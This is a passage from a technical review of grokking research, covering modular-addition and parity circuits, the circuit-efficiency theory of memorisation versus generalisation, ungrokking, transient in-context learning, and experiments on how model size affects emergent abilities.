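| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays high |
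| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The circuit grew for 8,000 steps while performance on the sums held back from training barely changed. Performance jumped only during cleanup, when the network got rid of what it had memorised. An ability can therefore appear suddenly even when its circuit formed gradually.

The delay occurs because both mechanisms contribute to the same logits. On a sum that was not in the training data, the memorising components have no stored answer and in effect add noise. The circuit's contribution has to outweigh that noise before the right answer gets the highest logit. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, accuracy during training was higher than with the full network, so the network could already generalise before it had removed the noise. This sudden improvement differs from the scoring effect that Schaeffer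 and colleagues described, because the loss on held-back sums, which is a continuous score, also dropped suddenly.

The sum of the squared parameters fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drove both. The theory of circuit efficiency explains why weight decay favours the generalising circuit. Without weight decay, this network never grokked and its excluded loss never rose, so the circuit probably never formed. However, Power and colleagues' division run did eventually generalise without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the brief instabilities common in such runs push the network towards simpler solutions, much as weight decay does.

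*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This limits their use for predicting jumps. Nanda and colleagues suggest a version for modular addition that doesn't require knowing the final frequencies. It excludes each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and takes the largest resulting loss. But researchers still have to know in advance that the network will use waves.

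### Hidden progress in learning parity

Another simple task, called sparse parity, shows the same pattern without clock arithmetic. The input is a string of bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a few of them, usually three. The network isn't given the positions of those bits. With 50 bits there are 19,600 possible trios, and a guess with two right bits and one wrong one does no better than chance.

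Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on sparse parity, with new random examples at every step. Accuracy usually stayed at chance for a long time and then rose rapidly. Two findings suggest that the networks made gradual progress during the flat stretch rather than searching at random for the right bits. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. The weights also moved steadily away from their starting values during this stretch, in a way that did not happen when the networks were trained on noise.

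They could work out the cause exactly for an idealised network. This network divides the inputs into three groups, with one of the hidden bits in each, computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the three sums together. Every weight starts at 1. The weights on irrelevant bits stay there on average, while the weight on each hidden bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. Since all three are equal, each weight w follows

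dw/dt = w², so w = 1 / (1 − t)

Suppose there are 100 bits in each group. The 99 irrelevant ones add random noise of about ±10 to the sum, so the network can't do much better than chance until w is about that large. Treating the noise as normally distributed gives these accuracies:

| Time t | Weight on each hidden bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 53% |
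| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.96 | 25 | 98% |

The weights grow continuously from the start of training, and faster as they get larger, but their effect on accuracy is too small to notice for most of the run.

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network on parity, showing it the same 1,000 examples repeatedly, and observed grokking. To find how many of the network's 1,000 neurons its predictions depended on, they removed as many of the weakest as they could at each stage without changing those predictions. The network needed many neurons during memorisation, but the number fell to six or eight when its accuracy on new examples jumped. A network can compute the parity of three bits with eight neurons, one for each combination of their values, and Merrill and colleagues also found a design with six. They speculate that the trained networks use something similar,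 so the circuit is less firmly identified than the one for modular addition.

The few neurons that ended up controlling the network's output were nearly inactive during memorisation. On average, their weights were about as large as those of other neurons until slightly before the jump, then grew rapidly. This looks less gradual than modular addition, where the circuit grew for thousands of steps beforehand. Part of the difference may come from the measure, since average weight size could hide small early changes like those Barak and colleagues tracked. Either way, the length of the hidden build-up in one task is a poor guide to its length in another.

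Merrill and colleagues also found that the "memorisation" phase can include some generalisation. In modular addition, their network's accuracy on held-back sums was above chance well before the jump. It matched the share of sums that a network could get right by looking up the same two numbers in the opposite order. The network had apparently learned that order doesn't matter before it learned to add.

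### Later checks on the modular addition circuit

Networks that learn modular addition don't all have the same circuit. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) described an alternative to the rotation procedure, which raised doubts about whether we can learn much about other networks from a circuit found in one. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), at a more abstract level both circuits divide the problem into a few simpler ones, each of which narrows down the possible answers, and then find the answer that satisfies them all. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the two kinds of network also have geometrically related internal representations, and that networks tend to learn the same pattern of logits. The paper's method applies only to modular addition.

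*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirms that simpler networks without attention heads also use waves. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. The frequency that is initially strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest, until it dominates the neuron. A single neuron gives a noisy answer, but neurons with the same frequency have evenly spread phases (the positions of their waves), so their errors cancel when the network adds their outputs. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) also treats the wave circuit as established, but says existing work only partly explains why training on sums produces waves.

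The most direct challenge concerns the timing. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with a single layer of 256 neurons on 30% of the sums modulo 97. When a network first got 99% of its training sums right, its accuracy on the held-back sums was zero. Swaroop then replaced the learned weights with perfectly regular waves, keeping each neuron's main frequency and the phases of its waves. The resulting network got 85% of the held-back sums right. The same procedure applied to random weights scored about 1%, so the procedure alone does not account for the accuracy.

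Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there, whereas Nanda and colleagues found that their network did not use the key frequencies during memorisation. The two findings are compatible if the weights contain the right frequencies and phases before the network can use them. In support of this, the rebuilt networks did much worse when Swaroop kept the learned wave heights and biases, with accuracies of 37% to 63% depending on how many training labels were wrong, so the original networks evidently needed more than a final cleanup of the output. Swaroop's result comes from a single author and one simple architecture, and the procedure failed for one of the five types of neuron tested.

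The experiments with wrong labels fit less well with the idea that an ability appears when its circuit does. When 30% of the labels were wrong, the trained network scored 0.4% on held-back sums and never grokked, but a version rebuilt from its frequencies and phases scored 96%. So a network can contain most of what it needs for a general solution and still get almost every held-back sum wrong. He and colleagues likewise find that memorisation involves a distorted form of the same competition between frequencies that later leads to the general solution. In these networks, the memorising and generalising circuits are less separate than in the usual account of grokking.

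### How far the small-network evidence reaches

Grokking alone is poor evidence that a circuit has formed. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delayed improvement in other statistical methods, including linear regression, which has no hidden layers where a circuit could form. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in networks trained on algorithmic tasks. Grokking can therefore happen outside arithmetic, but it depends heavily on the training setup. The evidence for a circuit in modular addition comes from reverse-engineering the network and intervening on it, which researchers have done for few other examples of grokking.

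Grokking also depends on repeated passes over a limited set of examples. Nanda and colleagues' network generalised at once when trained on 60% or more of the sums, and did not generalise within 40,000 steps when trained on 20% or less. They then trained a network to add five-digit numbers, using new sums at every step. The network almost never saw the same sum twice, so memorising them would not have helped, and it did no better on old examples than on new ones. The loss still fell in abrupt drops as the network learned to produce different digits of the answer. When trained on only 700 sums, the network memorised first and grokked later. The abrupt drops without repeated sums, together with Barak and colleagues' results on parity, mean that sudden learning doesn't require memorisation. For a language model that sees most of its text only a few times, the gradual growth of a hidden circuit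 may be a better guide to sudden learning than competition between that circuit and memorisation.

Another limitation is that each of these networks learned a single task with a known, exact rule. The researchers could write down the right answer to every possible question and recognise sines and cosines as a way to add. Nobody can write such a rule for most of what language models do, such as answering exam questions in law. In a language model, circuits for different tasks may also share components or compete for them. Learning one task could then interrupt the learning of another, which single-task experiments can't reveal.

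The small-network studies offer only hints about the effect of model size. In Swaroop's experiments, networks with 96 or more neurons learned modular addition, while those with 64 or fewer did not reach high accuracy. Barak and colleagues found that wider networks learned parity in fewer steps, but that adding neurons beyond a certain width helped little.

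## Circuit efficiency: the theory and its tests

The idea that efficient circuits displace memorisation in language models is based on Varma and colleagues' theory of grokking. They tested the theory on one-layer transformers doing modular arithmetic and similar algebraic tasks.

### Why a network would switch

A network that has memorised its training examples can still lower its loss by raising its logits. Suppose there are 113 possible answers, and the right one has a logit of 5 while the others have 0. The loss is then 0.56. If every logit doubles, the network gives the same answer but the loss falls to 0.005. Varma and colleagues prove that once a network gets all its training examples right, multiplying its logits by any number above 1 lowers the prediction loss. Only weight decay limits the growth of the logits.

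Suppose the network contains two circuits that each get the training examples right. Their logits add, so the prediction loss depends only on the total, while the penalty on parameter norm depends on how much of that total each circuit supplies. Training can lower the overall loss by strengthening the circuit that needs less parameter norm to produce a given logit and weakening the other.

On this account, grokking occurs when a task has both a generalising and a memorising solution, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. Varma and colleagues used a simulation to test whether these conditions are enough. The simulation replaces the neural network with two fixed tables of answers, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. The generalising table is right on every example, while the memorising table is right on the training examples and confidently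 wrong on all others. Each weight is the product of two numbers, and the larger one number is, the faster training changes the other, so a low starting value makes a circuit slow to learn. One of these numbers started at 1 for the memorising circuit and at 0.005 for the generalising one.

When the generalising circuit also had the lower norm (1 against 2), the simulation grokked. The generalising circuit began to grow noticeably only at about step 2,500, then replaced the memorising one while the total parameter norm fell. When the researchers raised the generalising circuit's norm to 4, the loss on new examples never fell. When they let both circuits learn at the same speed, the loss on new examples fell at the same time as the training loss.

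### A worked example with two circuits

How completely the efficient circuit takes over depends on how fast the norm grows with the logit. In Varma and colleagues' model, a circuit that produces a logit of w has a norm of

P × w^(1/κ)

where P is the norm it needs for a logit of 1. The exponent comes from the way simple networks scale: in one with κ layers, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^κ. If κ is 1, a circuit needs twice the norm to double its logit. If κ is 3, it needs only 1.26 times the norm.

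Take a generalising circuit with P = 1 and a memorising circuit with P = 2, and suppose they have to produce a total logit of 10 between them. If the generalising circuit supplies w of this, the weight decay penalty is proportional to

w^(2/κ) + 4 × (10 − w)^(2/κ)

The table gives this penalty for several ways of splitting the logit, along with the losses in a task with 113 possible answers.

| Generalising logit | Memorising logit | Penalty, κ = 1 | Penalty, κ = 3 | Loss on training examples | Loss on new examples |
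|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 400 | 18.6 | 0.005 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 260 | 17.6 | 0.005 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 125 | 14.6 | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2 | **80** | 10.3 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | **4.6** | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The loss on the training examples is the same in every row, so only the penalty determines which split training favours. With κ = 1, the split with the lowest penalty is 8 to 2. The memorising circuit remains, but the generalising circuit outweighs it on new examples. With κ = 3, the penalty is lowest when everything goes to the generalising circuit.

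Varma and colleagues prove the general result. Under ordinary weight decay, if κ is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit has any weight when the overall loss is at its minimum. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps a share proportional to

P^(−2κ / (2 − κ))

For κ = 1 this is P^(−2), which gives shares in the ratio 1 to 1/4, or 8 and 2 out of 10. Their simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3 and the split about 8.9 to 1.1.

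The theorem identifies the mixture with the lowest penalty but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. In the example with κ = 3, a network that only memorises has a penalty of 18.57. Shifting a logit of 0.15 to the generalising circuit raises the penalty to 18.66, and the penalty falls only as more is shifted. Weight decay would therefore hold back a generalising circuit that had barely begun to form, and something else would have to get it started. The theorem also assumes that both circuits produce the same logits on the training data and that their penalties add up, as they would if the circuits shared no parameters.

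### The critical dataset size

In the simulation, Varma and colleagues chose which circuit was more efficient. To explain why generalising circuits should be more efficient in real networks, they consider adding an example to the training data. If a circuit already gets the new example right, it doesn't have to change, and the norm it needs for a given logit stays the same. If it gets the example wrong, it has to store more, which takes extra norm. A generalising circuit always gets the new example right, while a memorising circuit nearly always gets it wrong. Memorising circuits therefore become less efficient as the dataset grows, and generalising circuits do not.

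With only a handful of examples, storing the answers should be cheaper than computing the rule. Somewhere in between is the critical dataset size, D_crit, at which the two are equally efficient:

P_mem(D_crit) = P_gen

Here P_mem(D) is the norm needed to memorise D examples at a given logit, and P_gen is the norm the generalising circuit needs. The theory doesn't specify how P_mem grows with D. If each memorised example added the same amount c to the squared norm, D_crit would be P_gen² / c, the number of examples at which memorising and generalising need the same norm.

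A network that has memorised its training data should eventually switch to the rule if the dataset is well above the critical size, and should go on memorising however long it trains if the dataset is well below it. The strength of weight decay affects how fast the network switches. It doesn't affect the critical size, because it multiplies both circuits' penalties by the same factor. In a task with few possible inputs, even the complete dataset may be smaller than the critical size. That could be why Power and colleagues' networks never got beyond memorisation on some of their tables, although a rule that is very slow to learn would give the same result.

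### Four predictions and their results

To compare efficiencies, Varma and colleagues needed networks that each had only one kind of circuit. They trained memorising networks on sums modulo 113 with random answers, so there was no rule to learn. They trained generalising networks on large datasets and checked that the wave-based addition circuit contributed over 95% of the size of the logits. As predicted, memorising networks trained on more examples needed a larger norm to reach the same logit, while generalising networks needed the same norm regardless of dataset size.

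The results varied considerably between random seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones. Tests with random answers may also underestimate how efficiently a network can memorise real sums. A network can store one answer for both 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 if they have the same answer, but randomly assigned answers usually differ.

The theory makes two more predictions about ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the rule loses it again. If the critical size depends on efficiency, a network that has grokked should go back to memorising when its dataset shrinks below that size, and the strength of weight decay shouldn't affect where this happens. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they had learned the rule, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, the networks still got its sums right but lost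 nearly all their accuracy on the others. Accuracy on those other sums changed sharply with the size of the subset, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The researchers found ungrokking in many of their nine other tasks, and in most of these the strength of weight decay again didn't affect the transition.

Ungrokking is the best evidence for the theory. These networks already had the generalising circuit, so they can't have failed because the rule was hard to find. Neural networks often forget old tasks when they learn new ones, but the researchers only removed examples and added nothing new to learn.

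The last prediction is semi-grokking, a late rise to middling accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. The theory allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it, since training might instead settle on one circuit. Varma and colleagues ran ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, including one with 83% accuracy on new sums. Many others stayed at a middling level for a long time before generalising fully. One run with 1,532 sums reached 55% accuracy after 8 million passes through the data, stayed there for another 10 million, then rose to 100% as its parameter norm suddenly fell. Varma and colleagues suspect that it had found a second, more efficient generalising circuit.

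Semi-grokking also revealed a problem with the critical size. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 sums ended with roughly 70% accuracy, but ungrokking networks reached the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. If the critical size depended only on how efficient memorising and generalising can be, the two dataset sizes should be similar. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because a network's starting point and training history affect which circuits it finds. They confirmed that, on small datasets, networks that had already learned the rule reached a lower training loss than networks that started from random parameters, so the latter had not found the best available solution.

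### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues' division network grokked without weight decay, although in the theory weight decay causes the switch. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest, but did not test, that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, also tends toward efficient circuits, though more weakly, and that this effect adds to that of weight decay. This would also explain why the delay is longer when weight decay is weaker.

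Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that parameter norm is not the cause. A network can sometimes fit its training data by changing its parameters only slightly. Its internal features then stay close to the random ones it started with, and its output is roughly a linear function of the changes:

f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + slope at w₀ × (w − w₀)

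Here w₀ stands for the starting parameters. Researchers call this lazy training, as opposed to rich training, in which the features themselves change. According to Kumar and colleagues, a network groks when it first fits the training data lazily, using features poorly suited to the task, and only later learns better ones.

Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 90% of the sums modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It grokked while its parameter norm rose. They then controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant makes training lazier, because smaller changes to the parameters are enough to fit the data. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, a small constant eliminated the delay and a large one lengthened it. Strong weight decay also eliminated the delay, and a larger constant brought it back. They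 therefore think that weight decay helps by pushing the network out of lazy training.

They agree with Varma and colleagues that the network moves from a solution that memorises to a later one that generalises, but they reject the idea that it moves because the second has a lower norm. However, they found that the transformer stopped behaving like a linear model early in training, well before it generalised, so the change from lazy to rich training can't fully explain the transformer's delay in generalising.

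*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces the need for weight decay partly to rounding errors. After a network has fitted its training data, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to scale up all the logits, which doesn't change any answer. As the logits grow, the loss calculation adds very large numbers to very small ones. At the commonly used 32-bit precision, adding less than about one ten-millionth to 1 has no effect. With two possible answers, this happens once the right answer's logit leads by about 16. The computer then records a loss of exactly zero, and the example no longer strengthens the right answer. When this happens to enough examples, learning stops.

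Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual formula for turning logits into probabilities with one that grows more slowly. A network trained without weight decay on 40% of the sums modulo 113 had done no better than guessing. With the new formula it grokked, even though its norm increased substantially. They also designed a training method that removes the part of each update that only scales the existing parameters. Networks trained this way generalised with no initial period of memorising. In their view, weight decay works mainly by preventing this scaling and the rounding errors it causes. Nanda and colleagues' failure to produce grokking without weight decay may therefore have been due to rounding errors, in which case it is poor evidence for the efficiency theory.

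These experiments show that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same for modular arithmetic and presents it as a challenge to the efficiency theory. But none of these results shows that the generalising circuit is less efficient than the memorising one. Efficiency compares the logit a circuit produces with the norm of that circuit, while these studies measured the norm of the whole network. That norm includes random starting weights that no circuit uses, and without weight decay nothing removes them. The network's norm can also rise because the logits are rising.

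Prieto and colleagues' training method is compatible with a broader version of the theory. If updates can't scale the parameters, the network can reduce its loss only by increasing the right answers' lead while its norm stays nearly the same, which makes it more efficient. Both groups cite a theorem by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, under which gradient descent on certain networks keeps increasing this lead relative to the norm, even without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues add that rounding errors can stop the process early. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that networks generalised quickly and consistently when the researchers periodically reset the parameters to their original norm, and attributes this to the size of the updates relative to the parameters.

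With weight decay, the norm behaves as Varma and colleagues would expect. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), 14 of 20 runs had a delay between memorising and generalising, and in all 14 the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation. Runs in which the norm fell faster grokked sooner. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that, for a given network, task and strength of weight decay, grokking happened at almost the same norm each time. Across a tenfold range of learning rates, that norm stayed between 48.7 and 49.1, while the time to grok changed sevenfold.

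The direction of cause is still uncertain, because a network that has found the rule may be able to shrink its parameters without losing accuracy. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) comes closer to a causal test by changing how the parameters are updated. With standard training, the networks grokked. With several other update methods, such as sending error signals back through fixed random connections, they fitted the training sums but their accuracy on the others stayed near zero for 15,000 passes. According to the paper, weight decay normally removes weight that has no effect on the training outputs, but these methods keep it in place. The amount of such weight at the end of training cleanly separated the networks that had grokked from those that had not. This supports an active role for weight decay, but it doesn't require two competing circuits. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*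 (2026) cites work that describes grokking more simply, as a gradual reduction of the norm among solutions that already fit the training data.

### What the theory leaves open for language models

Varma and colleagues expect circuits, efficiency and speed of learning to matter in realistic models too, but they see difficulties in applying the theory there. The definition of efficiency assumes that each circuit predicts all of the training data correctly. A language model needs many families of circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, and none of them does this. For example, a circuit that adds numbers without carrying gets 23 + 45 right and 27 + 45 wrong. Multiplying its logits makes its wrong answers more confident as well as its right ones, so there is no simple way to compare its norm with that of a circuit that adds correctly.

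Such partial circuits also make a sudden switch less likely. Modular addition produces a sudden switch because it has only two groups of circuits. The model quickly learns an inefficient group that memorises, and more slowly learns an efficient group that generalises. If a model can move from stored sums to addition without carrying, and then to the full procedure, its accuracy may rise in several small steps. Varma and colleagues also point out that parameter norm is only one constraint on a network. Circuits can interfere with one another, for example, or compete for the limited space in which a model passes information between layers.

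Even in small networks, efficiency explains only which circuit dominates once both are available, not why the generalising circuit forms or why it forms slowly. Varma and colleagues set the slow start by hand in their simulation and list its cause among the unsolved puzzles. The gradual growth of hidden features that Barak and colleagues found in parity networks is a better starting point for explaining it.

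The theory doesn't include the number of parameters in the network either. Larger models often train on more data, which could take them past the critical dataset size for a particular task. But that would be an effect of the data, so a small model trained on the same text should also switch, unless the critical dataset size depends on the size of the model.

### In-context learning that appears and then fades

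The closest test of the theory on a task somewhat like language modelling involves in-context learning, here in the narrow sense of using labelled examples in the input to label a new one. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labelled images followed by one to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the last image, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Since each character kept the same label throughout training, the network could also memorise the labels. To find out which method it was using, the researchers gave it sequences with the characters randomly relabelled 0 or 1, so that only matching would work.

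Accuracy on the relabelled sequences rose, then gradually fell, while the training loss kept improving. The network had first learned the more general method and then replaced it with memorised labels, the reverse of grokking. Someone who watched only the training loss would not have noticed the ability disappearing.

Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, prevented the fading for as long as the researchers trained the networks. They concluded that in-context learning was the solution with the lower norm, and Varma and colleagues likewise suggested that circuit efficiency explains the effect. Other results fit this explanation. Applying weight decay only to the layers that probably store the labels also reduced the fading, while applying it only to the attention layers did not prevent it. Networks also relied on in-context learning more strongly, and for longer, when they had more labels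 to memorise, as when 256,000 images showed 12,800 characters rather than 1,600.

The behaviour without a penalty is harder to reconcile with the theory. Varma and colleagues suggested that grokking can occur without weight decay because gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits. Here the network moved away from what seems to be the more efficient circuit, so any such preference was too weak to stop it. Singh and colleagues suspect that matching is never quite perfect, so memorised labels can reach a slightly lower loss. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a similar process in another task, in which a method that fits the training data better, but may be more complex, slowly replaces one that works better on unfamiliar data. Varma and colleagues' theorem rules this out by assuming that both circuits produce the same logits on the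 training data. If one circuit predicts that data better, the advantage can outweigh its higher norm.

The effect of weight decay also depends on its strength and on where it applies. In Singh and colleagues' networks, the fading returned when weight decay was too strong. In the simplified model of *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), in-context learning fades only if weight decay applies to the attention head that carries it out. The direction of the change also depends on the task. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) reports the same fading with handwritten characters, but when the task was to predict points on a wave, the network memorised first and learned to use the context later.

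In Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments, adding layers had no consistent effect on the fading, but wider networks reached higher accuracy on the relabelled sequences and lost it more slowly. The researchers then trained networks on data that allowed only one of the two methods. Greater width consistently improved memorising but not in-context learning, which suggests that width helped in the original task by reducing the competition between the two methods for space in the network. If so, a larger network can keep a general circuit for longer without that circuit becoming better or more efficient.

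Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined the circuits directly in two-layer transformers. The method that eventually replaced in-context learning was only partly memorisation. The network remembered which label belonged to a character, but it could give that label only if it appeared in the sequence. Both methods used the same second-layer attention heads. The switch occurred in the first layer, where heads that had attended to the previous token began attending to their own position. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved almost exactly as before, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the switch stopped.

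Two circuits that share components do not have separate norms for training to trade against each other, so the worked example's assumption does not hold for them. They can also help each other form. In these networks, in-context learning could not develop quickly by itself and depended on the slower, parallel development of the method that later replaced it. In-context learning lasted only when the researchers changed the data so that the image to be labelled exactly matched one in the sequence, which removed the advantage of using memorised labels.

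## Experiments on model size and memorisation, and whether they carry over to pretraining

To explain why an ability would appear only in large models, Huang and colleagues extended Varma and colleagues' theory to models of different sizes. They measured how size affects the competition between circuits, then used their results to turn a simple task into an emergent ability.

### Two curves and four regimes

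Huang and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They varied model size by changing the width, which is how many numbers a model uses to represent each token.

Their first curve shows the critical dataset size, at which the two circuits are equally efficient in Varma and colleagues' theory. They trained models of each width on 2,000 to 4,000 sums, using 11 random seeds for each combination, and looked for the number of training sums at which the models got nearly all the held-back sums right. The critical dataset size fell as models got larger, from about 4,000 sums at width 32 to about 3,000 at width 64.

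The second curve shows memorisation capacity, the number of arbitrary examples a model can store. To measure it, Huang and colleagues assigned random answers to all 12,769 sums and counted how many a model could learn. Capacity rose with width and varied little between seeds.

Since one curve falls with model size and the other rises, they cross. Huang and colleagues use them to define four regimes.

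| Regime | Number of training examples | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | More than it can memorise | Memorises some examples, then begins to learn the rule, so accuracy rises on training and new examples together |
| Ungrokking | Within its capacity, but below the critical size | Memorises everything and never learns the rule |
| Semi-grokking | Close to the critical size | Memorises everything, then reaches middling accuracy on new examples |
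| Grokking | Above the critical size, but within its capacity | Memorises everything, then switches to the rule |

Here "ungrokking" also covers networks that never learned the rule. In the progression regime, the model learns the rule because that is the only way to reduce its training loss further. Its parameter norm rises as it learns the rule, whereas in grokking the norm falls.

The regimes also explain double descent, in which larger models first get better on new examples, then worse, then better again. With 2,600 training sums, the narrowest models partly learned the rule because they couldn't memorise everything. Models of width 24 to 40 could memorise everything and scored zero on new sums, while wider models began to generalise again. With 4,000 or 5,000 sums the dip disappeared, as expected from the crossing curves. Huang and colleagues also predicted that a harder rule would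 raise the critical dataset size and deepen the dip. When they replaced a + b with (a + b)² and used 3,000 examples, models of width 24 scored zero on new examples, which had not happened with plain addition.

The evidence for the falling curve is weaker than the evidence for the rising one. Huang and colleagues inferred the critical size from accuracy at the end of training and did not measure how efficient the circuits were at each width. A narrow model that was still slowly learning the rule would therefore look the same as one that needed more data. In one of Varma and colleagues' runs, learning the rule took millions of passes through the training data.

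On real text, the trend may even reverse. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, trained small transformers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and found that larger models needed more reviews to generalise well. The two results aren't directly comparable, because sentiment has no exact rule and Zhu and colleagues define the critical data size by test accuracy alone. They also had to multiply the models' starting weights by ten to produce grokking at all. Still, their result makes it risky to assume that larger language models need fewer examples to learn a general solution.

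### Turning addition into an emergent ability

In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 training sums in ordinary modular addition with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples whose answers were random, so a model could only memorise them. A plus or minus sign in the input showed which task an example belonged to. The models ranged from one layer of width 64 to eight layers of width 1,024.

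A model of width 64 trained only on addition got almost every held-back sum right. Models also trained on the random subtractions got almost none of them right until they were about 1,570 times larger.

This experiment comes closer than any described earlier to deriving an emergent ability from competition between circuits. It is a controlled comparison, and the jump appears across model sizes rather than during one model's training. But several details make the experiment hard to interpret.

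The factor of 1,570 may depend on which sizes the researchers chose. A standard transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, plus those that convert tokens into numbers and back. By this count, the smallest model in the experiment has about 64,000 parameters and the largest about 101 million, a ratio of almost 1,600. So 1,570 seems to be the ratio between the largest and smallest models tested, and a finer set of sizes could give a different factor.

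Huang and colleagues also report only the best of three runs at each size. If 10% of runs at some size succeed, at least one of three will succeed 27% of the time, and if half succeed, 88% of the time. Taking the best run can therefore make a gradual rise in the success rate look steeper. The small models' near-zero scores aren't due to a single unlucky run, because all three runs failed, but a success rate of 20% would still produce three failures about half the time.

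Larger models in the experiment generally had both more layers and greater width, so the results can't show which of the two helped. For simplicity, Huang and colleagues judged generalisation by accuracy on held-back sums, although Nanda and colleagues' method for identifying the wave circuit was available for this task. They therefore don't know whether the failed models had no addition circuit, or had one whose output the memorised answers overrode.

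The smallest model was also close to failing even without the second task, because 3,000 sums is roughly the critical dataset size at width 64. A model that must build a memorising circuit for the random subtractions might need little extra to store the sums in it. That would make memorising the sums more efficient and raise the critical size above 3,000. Training on more sums would test this, but Huang and colleagues used 3,000 throughout.

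### Is the small model short of room?

Huang and colleagues attribute the result mainly to capacity. They argue that a small model uses its parameters to memorise, while a model with far more capacity than the data require can use the spare parameters for a generalising circuit.

A rough calculation suggests that the small models were not that short of capacity. Song and Ye trained similar transformers on random answers and found that they store about 0.785 bits per parameter. A random answer with 113 possibilities contains log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits. Memorising 3,000 sums and 3,000 random subtractions would then take about 52,000 parameters, or about 78,000 with 6,000 random subtractions. Huang and colleagues report a threshold of around 100 million parameters. Differences in architecture and training, such as the strength of weight decay, could reduce their models' capacity, but they would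 have to reduce it more than a thousandfold to explain the gap.

Huang and colleagues also found that the number of random examples had little effect on the threshold, although a pure capacity account predicts that more facts require a larger model. The finding is weaker evidence against that account than it seems, because going from 3,000 to 6,000 random examples raises the estimated requirement by only half, and a shift that small could fall between two neighbouring model sizes in the experiment.

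An experiment in the paper's appendix points to another cause, interference between the tasks. Huang and colleagues divided each layer's MLP into two sections, one that processed only additions and one that processed only the random subtractions. The models then learned addition at much smaller sizes. The split added no neurons and left each task with fewer than before, so extra capacity can't explain the improvement. The split may have helped because the two tasks no longer changed the same parameters. Huang and colleagues read this result as support for their explanation, but interference explains it at least as well as a shortage of capacity does.

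Song and Ye's own experiments give another reason to doubt that capacity determines when a model switches from memorising to learning the rule. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the possible divisions for various clock sizes, changing only the width. According to Huang and colleagues' diagram, a model with room for the whole training set should memorise it first and generalise later. Many of the smaller models had enough room but learned the rule without delay.

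They explain this as a race. To time memorising separately, they measured how long each model took to learn the same quantity of random answers. If f is the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill, then

passes needed to memorise ≈ 12.1 × e^(11.1 × f)

A model with twice the capacity the data require (f = 0.5) needs about 3,100 passes to memorise them, while one with ten times the required capacity (f = 0.1) needs about 37. Larger models also learn the rule faster, but the time this takes falls less steeply with size. Small models therefore learn the rule before they memorise the data, while models beyond a certain size memorise first. Across ten clock sizes, the model size at which the two times were equal tracked the size at which grokking began in every run (rank correlation 0.988), but was typically about 48% too high. It therefore predicts the ranking more reliably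 than the exact size, and the offset changed with the training settings.

So in this task a larger model was more likely to memorise first, and the small models could generalise without extra parameters. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' mixed experiment, where at least half of the data had no rule to find. But it means that their result depends on the mixture, and that a larger model doesn't automatically favour generalising circuits.

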